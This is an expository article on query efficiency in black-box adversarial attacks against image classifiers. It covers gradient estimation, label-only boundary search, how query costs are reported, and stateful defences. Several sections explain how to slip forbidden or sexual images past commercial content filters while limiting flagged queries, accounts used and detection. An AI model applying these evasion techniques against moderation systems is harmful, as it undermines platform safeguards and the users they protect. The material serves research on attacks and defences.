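# Query efficiency in black-box adversarial attacks: step sizes, memory and query budgets

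## What a black-box attacker sees and why queries run into the thousands

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, usually too little for a person to notice, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. An attacker who has the model's weights can find one with little computation, because backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, also gives the direction in which to change each pixel. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and can only send the model an input and read the answer, which counts as one query.

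*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a million-query attack on one commercial image filter would cost about $2,400. Operators can also limit the rate of requests or watch for large numbers of near-identical images. Much of the research since 2017 has therefore tried to use fewer queries. A common diagnosis is that attacks waste queries because they keep a fixed step size and pick new directions at random, ignoring what earlier queries returned. Judging that diagnosis requires knowing how much a single query can reveal at best, which is very little. Most of the experiments used image classifiers that are now outdated, but this part of the argument is arithmetic and still holds.

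### One classifier, two kinds of access

Several of the early attack papers targeted Inception v3, an image classifier. It takes a picture of 299 × 299 pixels in three colour channels, or 268,203 numbers, and returns a confidence score for each of the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The attacker has a photograph x with its correct label y and wants a changed photograph x′ that the model misclassifies. A limit on the distortion keeps x′ close to x. An ℓ∞ limit caps the largest change in any single number, and an ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change.

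A targeted attack must produce a wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, which is much harder than an untargeted attack, where any wrong label counts. In a deliberately hard test in *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) took an image that Inception v3 classified as a bagel with 97% confidence and tried to make the model classify it as a grand piano, a label that started at 0.0006%.

What a query returns depends on the attacker's access. For untargeted attacks, *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) defines S(x′) as the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the right one, so the attack succeeds exactly when S is positive. A score-based attacker sees the scores and can compute S, while a decision-based attacker sees only the predicted label, which amounts to the sign of S.

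A decision-based attacker gets much less information from each query than a score-based one. If a small change lowers the bagel's score from 97.0% to 96.9%, the score-based attacker learns that the change points in a useful direction, while the decision-based attacker learns only that the model still labels the picture a bagel. Small changes affect the label only near the decision boundary, the surface where S equals zero. For this reason, the two kinds of attack usually work in opposite directions. A score-based attack starts at the clean photograph and increases the loss while staying within the distortion limit. A decision-based attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves back towards the original, reducing the distortion. The starting image can be random noise for an untargeted attack or a photograph of the target class for a targeted one.

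Real services often reveal more than a label but less than a full set of probabilities. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, it returned "confidence scores" that did not add up to one, for a list of labels whose length varied with the picture. They still got it to label a photograph of skiers as a dog. They also ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 at each level of access, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries with full scores, 49,624 with only the top label and its score, and 2.7 million with the label alone. Attacks are expected to need more queries when each response contains less information, but the label-only figure is also high because the method was crude. To replace the missing score, they sent 50 noisy copies of an image and counted how often the target label ranked first. Each gradient estimate needed 50 such scores and so took 2,500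 queries. Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries.

### Estimating a gradient from answers alone

A score-based attacker wants the gradient of the loss, the list of numbers that records how fast the loss changes as each pixel value changes. Queries return only values of the loss, but two nearby values are enough to find its slope along a line. Write f for the loss, v for a direction of length one and δ for a small distance. For a smooth function,

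f(x + δv) ≈ f(x) + δ · ⟨∇f(x), v⟩,

where ⟨∇f(x), v⟩ is the inner product of the gradient with v, in other words the slope of the loss in direction v. Rearranging gives the finite-difference estimate

⟨∇f(x), v⟩ ≈ (f(x + δv) − f(x)) / δ.

*On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms* (Cheng, Wu and Zhu, 2021) proves that the error of this estimate is at most Lδ/2 if the gradient changes at a rate of at most L. A smaller δ therefore gives a better estimate, until the difference in scores is too small to distinguish from rounding and noise.

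Each direction v gives only one slope, so the obvious way to recover the whole gradient is to change one input number at a time. For Inception v3, that takes one query at x and one for each of the 268,203 inputs, or 268,204 in all. ZOO, an attack by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, used a more accurate symmetric method, which queries on both sides of x and needs 536,406 queries for a full gradient. These counts are for a single gradient, and an attack may need hundreds of steps.

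ZOO therefore never computed a full gradient on Inception v3. It picked 128 coordinates at a time, estimated the slope along each, and adjusted them before picking another 128. For untargeted attacks, it also restricted the change to a coarse 32 × 32 grid, which it then enlarged to full size. With a cap of 1,500 iterations, it succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images. Each image required up to 192,000 slope estimates, or about 384,000 queries at two per estimate. The attack that made the model classify a bagel as a grand piano succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries by the same calculation.

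An attacker can succeed with a poor gradient estimate, though, as long as it points more toward the true gradient than away from it. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took a single large step on each of 1,000 ImageNet images, using the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the coordinates and a random sign for the rest. The step still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of the images.

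Natural evolution strategies, or NES, exploit this. In the 2018 attack by Ilyas and colleagues, each query adds Gaussian noise to all the pixels at once. The attack draws a noise pattern u, queries the score at x + σu and x − σu, and weights u by the difference. It averages the weighted patterns from 25 such pairs, or 50 queries, and moves every pixel by a fixed 0.01 according to the sign of that average, staying inside the distortion limit. It then discards the patterns and draws 25 new ones for the next round. The median of 11,550 queries is about 231 rounds. Ilyas and colleagues describe NES as two to three orders of magnitude more query-efficient than ZOO-style estimation, but they ran no direct comparison, since ZOO minimises ℓ2 distortion and their attack obeys an ℓ∞ limit.

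### What q directions can capture

An estimate from so few directions is usually judged by the squared cosine of the angle between it and the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect direction and 0 for a useless one. This is the right measure because, for a smooth loss, the progress that a well-chosen step can guarantee is proportional to it.

Suppose the attacker measures the slope along q random directions, all of length one and perpendicular to each other, in a space of d dimensions. Cheng and colleagues show that the best possible use of those measurements is to project the gradient onto the subspace that the q directions span, and that the expected squared cosine is then

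q / d.

This is because, by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared cosines between the gradient and a complete set of d perpendicular directions add up to 1. If the directions are random, each squared cosine has the same expected value, 1/d, so the expected sum for q of them is q/d.

An image of 224 × 224 × 3 values, another common input size, has d = 150,528. With q = 20, the expected squared cosine is 20/150,528, or about 0.00013. That corresponds to a cosine of about 0.0115 and an angle of 89.3 degrees, so the estimate is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. Guaranteed progress per step falls to about 1/7,500 of what the true gradient would give. The attacker would need about 1,500 directions to get a squared cosine of 0.01, and 75,264 to get 0.5.

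Measuring more directions before each move does not avoid this. In the convergence bound of Cheng and colleagues, doubling q halves the number of steps but doubles the queries each step needs, so the total stays the same. The bound is only a guide here, because it assumes a convex loss and a neural network's loss is not convex. Attacks finish after thousands of queries rather than hundreds of thousands because they only have to cross the boundary, which is close for most images, and don't need to reach the best possible adversarial image.

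The q/d argument applies equally to q randomly chosen pixels and q random noise patterns, so on average NES should capture no more of the gradient than ZOO's coordinates do. The distortion limit partly explains why NES still does better. An estimate from 25 coordinates shows which way to move only 25 pixels, while an estimate from 25 noise patterns provides a guess for all 268,203, though each guess is barely better than chance. Under an ℓ∞ limit every pixel may move by the same small amount, so the many slightly good guesses add up. By a rough calculation, for a gradient whose entries are of broadly similar size, the gain from one such step shrinks by a factor of √(q/d) for noise patterns and q/d for coordinates. With 25 directions on Inception v3, the difference is about a hundredfold. Neither paper measured this effect, but it is consistent with the gap they report.

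A better formula apparently could not extract much more information from the same answers. Ilyas and colleagues prove that NES nearly coincides with least squares, the standard statistical method for such problems, and that least squares is optimal when the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. To estimate the gradient with far fewer queries, the attacker therefore needs prior knowledge, either about images in general or about this gradient in particular.

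### Finding the boundary with labels alone

A decision-based attacker cannot use finite differences, because a small step in either direction usually leaves the label unchanged. But they can find a point on the decision boundary with few queries. They start with the original photograph and any image that the model labels differently, and query the blend halfway between them. If the blend's label differs from the original's, there is a boundary crossing between the blend and the original. If the labels match, there is one between the blend and the other image. The attacker keeps the half with that crossing, queries its midpoint, and repeats.

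Each query halves the remaining stretch of line, so n queries locate the crossing to within 1/2ⁿ of the line's original length. The ℓ2 version of HopSkipJumpAttack, the label-only attack of Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, stops this search when the remaining fraction of the line is below d^(−3/2). For d = 150,528 dimensions that takes 26 queries, and the ℓ∞ version, which stops at d^(−2), takes 35. The number of queries grows with the logarithm of the dimension, so doubling the number of pixels adds one or two queries.

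Most of the queries come after the attack reaches the boundary, when it estimates the gradient of S. It queries the model at random points nearby and records which ones the model misclassifies. The average direction to the misclassified points, minus the average direction to the others, points roughly along the gradient. The first estimate uses 100 queries, and the number grows with the square root of the iteration number, so a budget of 25,000 queries covers roughly 50 iterations. Binary search accounts for only about 1,300 of those queries.

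The search is still necessary because the probes are informative only near the boundary. Well inside a region, they all return the same label and give no information about direction. Some later attacks also use fewer queries to locate the boundary. *ADBA* (2024) compares pairs of candidate directions at an approximate boundary, which it sets from the median of the distribution of boundary distances.

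### Steps, radii, memory and waste

Papers use "step size" for two different lengths. The update step is how far the attack moves its current input in one iteration, and the sampling radius is how far from that input it places its probes. In NES, the update step is 0.01 per pixel and the sampling radius is typically 0.001. The gap is much larger in HopSkipJumpAttack. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which extends that attack to classifiers with random outputs, lists the parameters side by side. The update step is the remaining distance to the original image divided by the square root of the iteration number, and the sampling radius is that distance divided by d. On a 224 × 224 picture, where d is 150,528, the attack's first iteration tries to move the whole distance but places its probes at 1/150,528 of it. A complaint about fixed step sizes could concern either length, and the remedies differ.

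*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, in which the two lengths coincide because each probe is also the proposed move. The attack tries a random move along the boundary with a slight pull towards the original, and accepts it if the model still gets the image wrong. It was the first label-only attack that worked on ImageNet. On ResNet-50, another standard classifier, it needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, although the change became imperceptible long before that.

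The Boundary Attack is also a clear example of memoryless sampling, which means drawing new directions from a distribution that depends on earlier answers only through the position of the current input. NES draws its directions in the same way. It can carry momentum from old estimates into the next move, but it draws new noise patterns independently of the last ones. ZOO, an earlier attack, made more use of past results. Once its search grid grew large, it favoured pixels in regions that had recently changed most, and on the bagel picture this brought the first success forward from iteration 17,403 to 15,227. ZOO also kept running averages of past slopes, but Chen and colleagues found it better to reset them after the first success because they were out of date. The evidence from one image is not conclusive, but it suggests that in this 2017 attack, remembering where pixels had changed was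 useful and keeping old slope averages was harmful.

A query is wasted if it neither moves the input nor improves the choice of the next query. Binary search wastes no queries, since every answer determines where the next query goes. A rejected proposal in the Boundary Attack is almost entirely wasted, because the image doesn't move, the attack keeps no record of the direction, and the rejection only affects the acceptance rate used to tune the step lengths. Chen and colleagues identify these rejections as a source of the attack's inefficiency, and Brendel and colleagues suggested conditioning new proposals on recent successes and failures. NES wastes none of its 50 queries outright, since all of them contribute to a move, but it then discards what they revealed about the gradient, even though the next gradient is usually similar. Whether memoryless sampling is wasteful therefore depends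 on how much the discarded answers could have improved later queries.

Three competing approaches aim to reduce the number of queries. The first adapts the step size, because a step of the wrong length wastes even a good estimate. The second stores the answers to earlier queries and uses them to choose later ones. The third starts with better directions, such as smooth patterns or the gradients of a similar model, so that the attacker searches far fewer than 150,528 dimensions.

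## How query cost is counted and disputed

Papers on black-box attacks usually support claims of efficiency with a single figure, the average number of queries per adversarial example. This average depends on which images are included and when unsuccessful attacks are stopped, and it weights every query equally. Changing any of these choices can reverse the ranking of two attacks, so readers need to know how queries were counted before they can judge whether adaptive steps, memory or better directions save queries.

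### Averages that leave out the failures

Every experiment needs a query budget, because some images would otherwise keep the attack running indefinitely. An image that exhausts the budget counts as a failure. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark covering 29 query-based attacks, scores each attack on each model by its mean and median number of queries and its success rate. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses only photographs that the model classifies correctly before the attack, since a misclassified one would count as a success without any attack.

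Many papers then average queries over successful attacks only, which can be badly misleading. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Inception v3 on 10,000 images under an ℓ∞ limit, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. They compared NES with two versions of their own attack. One uses a time prior, which carries the gradient estimate over from step to step. The other also uses a data prior, which assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures.

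| Attack | Mean queries over successes | Failure rate | Mean queries on images NES solved | Queries per success if each failure costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 | about 4,590 |
| Time prior | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 | about 3,090 |
| Time and data priors | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 | about 1,600 |

The attack with the time prior has a slightly higher mean query count over successes than NES, but it halves the failures and needs 30% fewer queries on the images that NES solved. The mean is higher because of a selection effect. The harder images that NES fails on are left out of its average, while the attack with the time prior solves many of them after many queries, which raises its own average. It solved 88.4% of all images with a mean of 1,781 queries, but averaged only 1,214 on the 77.8% that NES also solved. The additional images, roughly a tenth of the total, must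 therefore have taken an average of at least 5,900 queries each. NES used 10,000 queries on each of those images without success.

Counting every failure at the full budget includes those wasted queries. For every 100 images, NES succeeds on 77.8, averaging 1,735 queries each, and uses 10,000 on each of the other 22.2. That makes about 357,000 queries, or 4,590 per success. This figure is relevant to an attacker who works through many images, gives up on any image after 10,000 queries and doesn't mind which ones succeed. By this count, the time prior needs about a third fewer queries than NES, and the two priors together need almost two thirds fewer.

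The same correction can reverse which attack looks more efficient. When Ilyas and colleagues attacked VGG16, an older classifier, under an ℓ2 limit, their attack with both priors averaged 594 queries, less than half the 1,244 for NES. But it failed on 17.2% of images, while NES failed on 11.6%. If each failure is counted as using the full query cap, their attack needs about 2,670 queries per success and NES about 2,560. They had tuned both attacks on Inception v3 and kept those settings for VGG16, so the reversal may be due more to tuning than to the priors.

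### Reporting data with a cap

Comparing attacks on the same images removes the selection effect. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) reports mean queries on the images that NES, the weakest of its baselines, solved, and calls this the fairer measure. However, this measure leaves out the images that a better attack solves and NES does not. It also slightly favors NES, which is randomized, because the images NES solved include some on which it was lucky.

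The average query count also depends on how to count images that NES solved but the new attack did not. On VGG16, the attack with both priors averaged 1,219 queries on the images NES solved, twice its average over its own successes. This is arithmetically possible only if that average includes some failures at or near the query cap.

Counting each failed run as if it had succeeded at the cap is also flawed, because the result depends on where the cap is set. A run that stops at 10,000 queries might have succeeded at 10,001, or never. Statisticians call such data censored, because the true number is known only to exceed the cap. If NES solved nothing more between 10,000 and 20,000 queries, doubling the cap would raise its queries per success from 4,590 to about 7,440, although the attack had not changed.

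Some attacks fail for reasons that have little to do with query efficiency. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* also tests a classifier of small images that its developers had trained on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. Even a white-box attack, which has the exact gradient, fooled that model on only 47.2% of images. Many of the remaining images may have no adversarial example within the distortion limit. Counting 20,000 queries, the budget in that test, for each of them would raise every attack's query count by a similar amount and make the attacks look more alike than they are.

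Taking the median over all images, including failures, partly avoids the problem, because the median is the same whether a failed image would have needed 11,000 queries or 11 million. This works only if the attack succeeds on more than half of the images. *Switching Transferable Gradient Directions for Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports results both with and without failures, and notes that the median with failures equals the 10,000-query cap whenever the success rate is below 50%.

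Medians also don't show how many queries the hardest images need. *ADBA*, the 2024 label-only attack, reports means below 800 queries and medians below 400, so a minority of images must need far more queries than the typical one. Its advantage over RayS, an earlier label-only attack with a similar success rate, is 30–40% by the mean and 50% by the median. The median suits an attacker who can pick among many images, but an attacker who needs one particular image to succeed has more reason to worry about the hardest ones.

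The safest way to report capped data is to keep every image in the denominator and give the success rate at several budgets, as *Square Attack* (2019) does alongside its failure rates, means and medians. Those success rates stay correct whatever would have happened beyond the cap. Comparing queries at a matched success rate is also a good option. If one attack solves 78% of images and another 95%, the comparison uses the 78% that needed the fewest queries under each attack. Ilyas and colleagues did this on Inception v3 and found that their attacks needed fewer queries than NES at every success rate. This is much better evidence for the time prior than its mean of 1,781 queries.

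### Distortion as the yardstick

Decision-based attacks need a different measure because they start with an image that is already misclassified. Success depends on how much distortion the experimenter will accept, so researchers either count the queries needed to reach a set distortion or measure the distortion that remains after a set number of queries.

A single reported result is one point on a curve of distortion against queries, and the curves of different attacks cross. In *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks*, Duwe, Münz and Hoos compared their own attack, DACES, with four others at up to 30,000 queries. On two ResNet classifiers, the Triangle Attack produced the smallest median distortion up to about 3,000 queries, and DACES did beyond that. Which attack looks better therefore depends on whether a paper reports results at 1,000 queries or at 10,000.

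To summarise the whole run, Duwe and colleagues use the area under the distortion curve,

AUC = Σ qᵢ · ‖δᵢ‖₂,

where qᵢ is the number of queries in step i and ‖δᵢ‖₂ is the ℓ2 distortion at that step. A smaller area is better. Dividing it by the total number of queries gives the average distortion over the run. On ResNet-50, the better variant of DACES has an area of 107,729, which works out at an average distortion of about 3.6. HopSkipJumpAttack averages about 4.1, and CGBA, an attack that searches along curved paths, about 12.6.

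An average over the run can hide how the run ended. An attack that stays at a distortion of 20 for its first 1,000 queries and at 2 for the next 29,000 has an area of 78,000. One that stays at 5 and then at 2.5 over the same queries has an area of 77,500. The two look about equal, although the first ends with a distortion one fifth smaller. Averaging areas over several classifiers can also mislead. CGBA has the smallest area on three of the seven ImageNet classifiers but the worst average, largely because of one very bad result on a hardened ResNet-101. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, HopSkipJumpAttack has the smallest area on three of four classifiers but a worse average than CGBA, because it does badly on the fourth. It is reasonable to report the area alongside distortions at particular budgets, but not instead of them.

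### When some queries cost more than others

All of these measures count every query equally. That makes sense if queries matter only because each one incurs a fee, but the fee is small. *From Head to Tail* (2025), a paper about attacks that reconstruct faces from a recognition system's training data, puts commercial face recognition at $0.001 or more per call, so 100,000 queries cost about $100. At $0.001 per call, reducing an attack from 1,735 queries to 1,117 saves 62 cents.

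Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that a plain count therefore measures the wrong thing. Their example is someone trying to get a forbidden image past a social network's filter. If the filter classifies an upload as harmless, the site posts it and nothing else happens. If the filter flags the upload, the site may restrict or close the account. Their cost model charges for the two separately:

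cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged.

Every query incurs a small base cost c₀, and every flagged query incurs an additional, much larger cost c_flagged. Whether a query is flagged depends on the model's output, regardless of what the image really shows. A harmless puppy photo that the filter misclassifies as pornography therefore counts as a flagged query, while a successful adversarial example does not.

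Existing attacks do poorly by this standard. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated a filter on ImageNet by treating each photograph's original label as the forbidden class. HopSkipJumpAttack needed a median of 1,752 queries to reach a median ℓ2 distortion of 10, and the model flagged 953 of them. The Boundary Attack needed 4,555, of which the model flagged 3,843. Shares of half or more are expected because these attacks search along the decision boundary and repeatedly query points on both sides of it. A score-based attack would do even worse because it starts from the clean image, so the model would flag almost every query until the attack succeeds.

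### Crossing the boundary only once

Binary search is the fastest way to locate the boundary, but about half of its queries fall on the flagged side. In a one-sided line search, the attacker instead starts at an image that the filter already lets through and moves towards the original in small equal steps until the filter flags one. This is slower, but each search produces only one flagged query.

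If the attacker divides the line into 10,000 steps, as Debenedetti and colleagues did for most of their attacks, a binary search takes about 13 queries, six or seven of them flagged. A full line search takes up to 10,000 queries, but only one is flagged. As a compromise, an attacker who can accept two flagged queries can take up to 100 coarse steps until the first flag, then up to 100 fine steps within the last coarse one, for at most 200 queries.

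This helps only when an attack measures distances to the boundary. HopSkipJumpAttack spends only 7% of its queries on those measurements. The other 93% are random probes around a boundary point, and the model flags about half of them wherever the boundary is roughly flat. Debenedetti and colleagues doubted that anyone could change the flagged share without already knowing something about the boundary's shape.

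They replaced the probes with OPT's method, a 2018 attack that measures the distance to the boundary along every random direction it tries. Later work had moved past OPT, and by total queries it is the least efficient of the four ℓ2 attacks they tested, at 9,731. With line searches, however, it needed only 686 flagged queries, fewer than HopSkipJumpAttack's 953, so the ranking of the attacks depends on how queries are counted.

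Across the attacks, flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but total queries rose 350- to 1,420-fold for the ℓ2 attacks. In the ablation results, the trade stopped being worthwhile for the modified HopSkipJumpAttack. It cut flagged queries from 953 to about 610 but raised unflagged ones from about 800 to 1.13 million, adding some 3,300 unflagged queries for each flagged query avoided. With the two-egg search, a compromise, it made more flagged queries than the original attack and about 30 times as many unflagged ones.

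The trade-off is far better for RayS, an ℓ∞ attack. Its flagged queries fell from 244 to about 103, while its total queries rose only from 328 to about 390. With the two-stage search and a rule for stopping early once a new direction is clearly better, RayS made fewer flagged queries and fewer queries overall.

Whether it is worth making 3,300 harmless queries to avoid one flagged query depends on the platform, and the evidence is thin. Debenedetti and colleagues used the rules that Facebook and Twitter published in 2023. Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photos in a single album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. From these rules, they guessed that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a harmless one. The modified HopSkipJumpAttack would cost more than the original at the lower end of that range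 and less at the upper end. The modified RayS would cost less than the original across the whole range.

They also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual content, using 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had marked as sexual, rightly or wrongly. To reach a median change of 32/255 per pixel value, which is visible, the original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged. The modified attack needed 311, with 79 flagged. At seven violations per account, the modified attack would use 12 accounts instead of 25. The test also showed that some of the queries in published totals could not be sent to a real service. Such a service accepts 8-bit images, whose pixel values can differ by no less than 1/255, while many attacks place queries much closer together than that.

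### Pricing both kinds of query

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that the line-search attacks treat harmless queries as if they didn't count. They estimate that such an attack can make about a million harmless queries for every 100 flagged ones. On a site that closes an account after ten violations, the 100 flagged queries use up ten accounts. At a limit of 2,400 posts a day, the million harmless queries use up more than 400 daily allowances, which Salmani and colleagues count as about 400 new accounts. Harmless queries clearly should count for something, but that figure seems too high, since an attacker with ten accounts could instead spread the queries over six weeks.

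They assign a cost of 1 to a harmless query and c* to a flagged one, and design an attack to minimise the total cost for any c*. Their search divides the remaining line in the ratio 1 : c* instead of in half, with the short piece at the safe end. With c* = 1 this is binary search, and as c* grows without limit it becomes the line search. At c* = 1,000, the first query is about a thousandth of the way along from the safe end. The filter will probably let it through, which adds only 1 to the total but rules out only about a thousandth of the line. If the filter flags it, the query adds 1,000 but narrows the line to about a thousandth of its length. In their test with c* = 1,000, binary search cost about 2.5 times as much as their search.

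They also found a way to reduce flags among the random probes. They move the centre of the probes from the boundary to a point slightly further from the original image, in the region that the filter accepts, so that fewer probes cross over. To compensate, they give the rare flagged answers more weight in the gradient estimate. This answers the doubt that Debenedetti and colleagues raised, but it assumes that the boundary is roughly flat nearby and that the line back to the original image crosses it at an angle that the attack can estimate.

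The gains depend heavily on c*. On one of the classifiers in Salmani and colleagues' main comparison, with c* = 2 and a total cost of 10,000, the changes reduced HopSkipJumpAttack's median ℓ2 distortion from 2.24 to 2.13. With c* = 1,000 and a total cost of 250,000, they reduced it from 23.72 to 12.28. Most of the improvement came from the new probes, as expected, since the attack spends nine tenths of its queries on probes. When c* was 10,000 or more, all four modified attacks beat the line-search version of HopSkipJumpAttack, even when only flagged queries were counted.

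A price per query is still a simplification, because accounts come in whole units. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) deals with a neighbouring problem, people who cast fake votes to push a language model up a public ranking, and prices the accounts directly. For N actions, with at most m per account, the cost is

⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector,

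where the brackets mean rounding up and c_detector is a one-off cost of preparing the attack. Applied to image filters, the formula implies that saving a few queries may save nothing. With seven violations per account, going from 79 flagged queries to 78 still takes 12 accounts, while going from 78 to 77 takes one fewer.

### Defences that compare queries

An operator can also compare queries with one another. Most users send unrelated pictures, while an attack sends hundreds or thousands of near copies of the same picture. *From Head to Tail* points out that an operator can easily notice such a series and cut it off. Defences built on this idea are called stateful, because the operator keeps a record of past queries and checks each new one against it.

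Older stateful defences, such as Blacklight and PIHA, find the most similar past query and reject the new one if the similarity exceeds a threshold. But two innocent images can be similar by chance, and the check uses nothing else in the query history. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines the whole series of queries, linking each new one to the most similar earlier ones to build a graph. An attack forms a recognisable pattern in the graph, with a cluster of probes around the current image, a short move, then another cluster. A statistical test of similarity clears most ordinary queries, and a neural network that takes graphs as input classifies the rest. To limit storage, the system keeps only suspicious graphs and resets them periodically.

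Li and colleagues tested the system on four image datasets against six attacks and report that it wrongly flagged 0.04% of ordinary queries. Adaptive attacks, which have weakened stateful defences, succeeded 77.63% of the time against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA in these tests, but only 4.08% against the new system. The false-positive rate is low, but it still means 400 ordinary queries wrongly flagged per million. Real traffic may also contain more innocent near copies than benchmark photographs do, because it includes reposts, crops and successive frames of the same video.

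In pricing flagged queries, Debenedetti and colleagues treat new accounts as the attacker's main expense. Li and colleagues assume that switching accounts costs almost nothing, so their defence has to recognise related queries no matter which account they come from. If it does, spreading an attack over 25 accounts would gain the attacker very little.

Reducing the number of flagged queries can also raise the total. A line search avoids flags by sending thousands of almost identical images, a pattern that stateful defences are designed to detect, and Debenedetti and colleagues leave such defences out of their cost model. An attack that draws few flags could therefore be the most conspicuous one available to a service that keeps records. If the service blocks a series after a certain number of similar queries, the attack's success rate within that number matters far more than its average over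 a budget of 10,000.

### Time and parallel queries

Attacks that use the same number of queries can take very different amounts of time. Duwe and colleagues point out that research on label-only attacks has considered only query efficiency. They ran attacks for 30,000 queries per image on the same type of GPU. On ImageNet, DACES took 25 seconds per image, CGBA 75, the Triangle Attack 126 and the evolutionary attack (1+1)-CMA-ES 300. (1+1)-CMA-ES generates one new image per iteration, while DACES works with a population of about 23. Hardware matters at least as much as the choice of attack. On a CPU, DACES needed 4,332 seconds, close to HopSkipJumpAttack's 4,743.

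These times come from a model running on the researchers' own machines. DACES's time of 25 seconds works out to 1,200 queries a second, a rate that a public service is unlikely to allow. With a remote service, the delay before each answer often matters more than the computation, and the total delay depends on how many queries the attacker can send at once. The attacker can send the probes for a gradient estimate together because they are independent, but each query in a binary search depends on the previous answer. In a long HopSkipJumpAttack run, the binary search queries therefore require about 1,300 rounds of waiting, while the far more numerous gradient probes could take as few as 50.

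Attacks that learn from earlier answers face the same constraint. In the comparison by Ilyas and colleagues, NES sent 100 queries per step, so its average of 1,735 queries took about 17 rounds. Their attack with both priors updates its estimate after every two queries, so the 703 queries it needed on the same images took about 350 rounds. If each round takes 0.2 seconds and the service accepts parallel requests, NES finishes in under 4 seconds and the attack with priors in about 70. If the service instead handles one request at a time, at 0.2 seconds per request, NES takes almost 6 minutes and the attack with priors less than two and a half. An attacker with many images can avoid most of the waiting by attacking them in parallel, so the number of rounds matters mainly to someone who needs to fool the classifier quickly with one particular image.

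## The case for adapting the step size

A random step that is too long almost always overshoots, and the attack rejects it. The attack accepts a step that is too short about half the time but gains almost nothing from it. The right length also shrinks as the attack approaches the best image it can reach, so an attack that keeps one length throughout wastes queries at the beginning, at the end, or both. *Boosting Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Gradient Priors* (2023) describes this shrinking in decision-based attacks, where successive adversarial images are fairly far apart at first and close together later.

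### Random search towards a hidden point

Suppose the best adversarial image is a single point in a space of d dimensions, at an unknown location a distance R from the current image. In each round the attacker adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and makes one query, which reveals only whether the new image is closer to the hidden point. The attacker moves to the new image if it is closer and otherwise stays put. No real classifier gives exactly this information, but the model shares the main features of the Boundary Attack: memoryless sampling, a yes-or-no answer and a distance to reduce.

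Write the noise as σz, where z is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, and let z₁ be the part of z that points straight at the hidden point. After the step, the squared distance is

R² − 2Rσz₁ + σ²‖z‖².

When d is large, ‖z‖² is very close to d. The new image is then closer whenever 2Rσz₁ is greater than σ²d. With the shorthand s = σd/R, that condition becomes z₁ > s/2. Since z₁ is a standard normal number,

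success probability = 1 − Φ(s/2),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x.

Long steps fail because, in many dimensions, nearly all of a random step goes sideways, which increases the distance to the point the search is trying to reach. That loss grows with the square of the step length, while the gain from the part of the step directed toward the point grows only in proportion to the length.

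A successful step reduces the distance by about (R/d)(s·z₁ − s²/2). Averaging over all steps, with failures counted as zero, gives

expected progress per query = (R/d) · [s·exp(−s²/8)/√(2π) − (s²/2)(1 − Φ(s/2))].

The bracket is called the normalized progress. Its derivative with respect to s is exp(−s²/8)/√(2π) − s(1 − Φ(s/2)), which is zero at s ≈ 1.22. At that point the normalized progress is about 0.202 and about 27% of steps succeed. Hans-Georg Beyer gives the full analysis in *The Theory of Evolution Strategies* (2001), a book on search methods based on random mutation and selection. The figures below follow from the two formulas.

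| Step length relative to the best | Steps that succeed | Progress relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 49.8% | 2% |
| 1/10 | 47.6% | 22% |
| 1/2 | 38% | 80% |
| 1 | 27% | 100% |
| 2 | 11% | 65% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 24% |
| 5 | 0.11% | 1% |
| 10 | 5 in 10 billion | practically none |

A step ten times too short still makes about a fifth of the possible progress, while one ten times too long makes almost none. The length only needs to be roughly right, since any step between a quarter of the best length and 2.3 times that length makes at least half of the possible progress.

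The best σ is 1.22R/d, which is proportional to the remaining distance R. The attacker in this model doesn't know R, so it can't calculate the best step size, but it can tell from the success rate whether the current step is too long or too short.

### The one-fifth rule

In *Evolutionsstrategie* (1973), Ingo Rechenberg, one of the founders of evolution strategies, gave a rule for adapting the step size. The algorithm lengthens the step if more than one in five steps succeeds and shortens it if fewer do.

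In the model above, the best success rate is 27% rather than 20%. Rechenberg also analysed a second model, in which the search has to move along a narrow corridor, and there the best success rate is 1/(2e), or about 18%. One fifth is a round number between the two. At a success rate of 20%, the search in the hidden-point model still makes 93% of the best possible progress.

The rule needs no extra queries, because it uses answers the attacker already has. One simple version multiplies the step by 1.22 after each success and divides it by the fourth root of 1.22, about 1.05, after each failure. Four failures then cancel one success, so the step length settles where one step in five succeeds. If the step starts out ten times too long, about 46 failures in a row bring it down to the right length, a small fraction of a run of thousands of queries.

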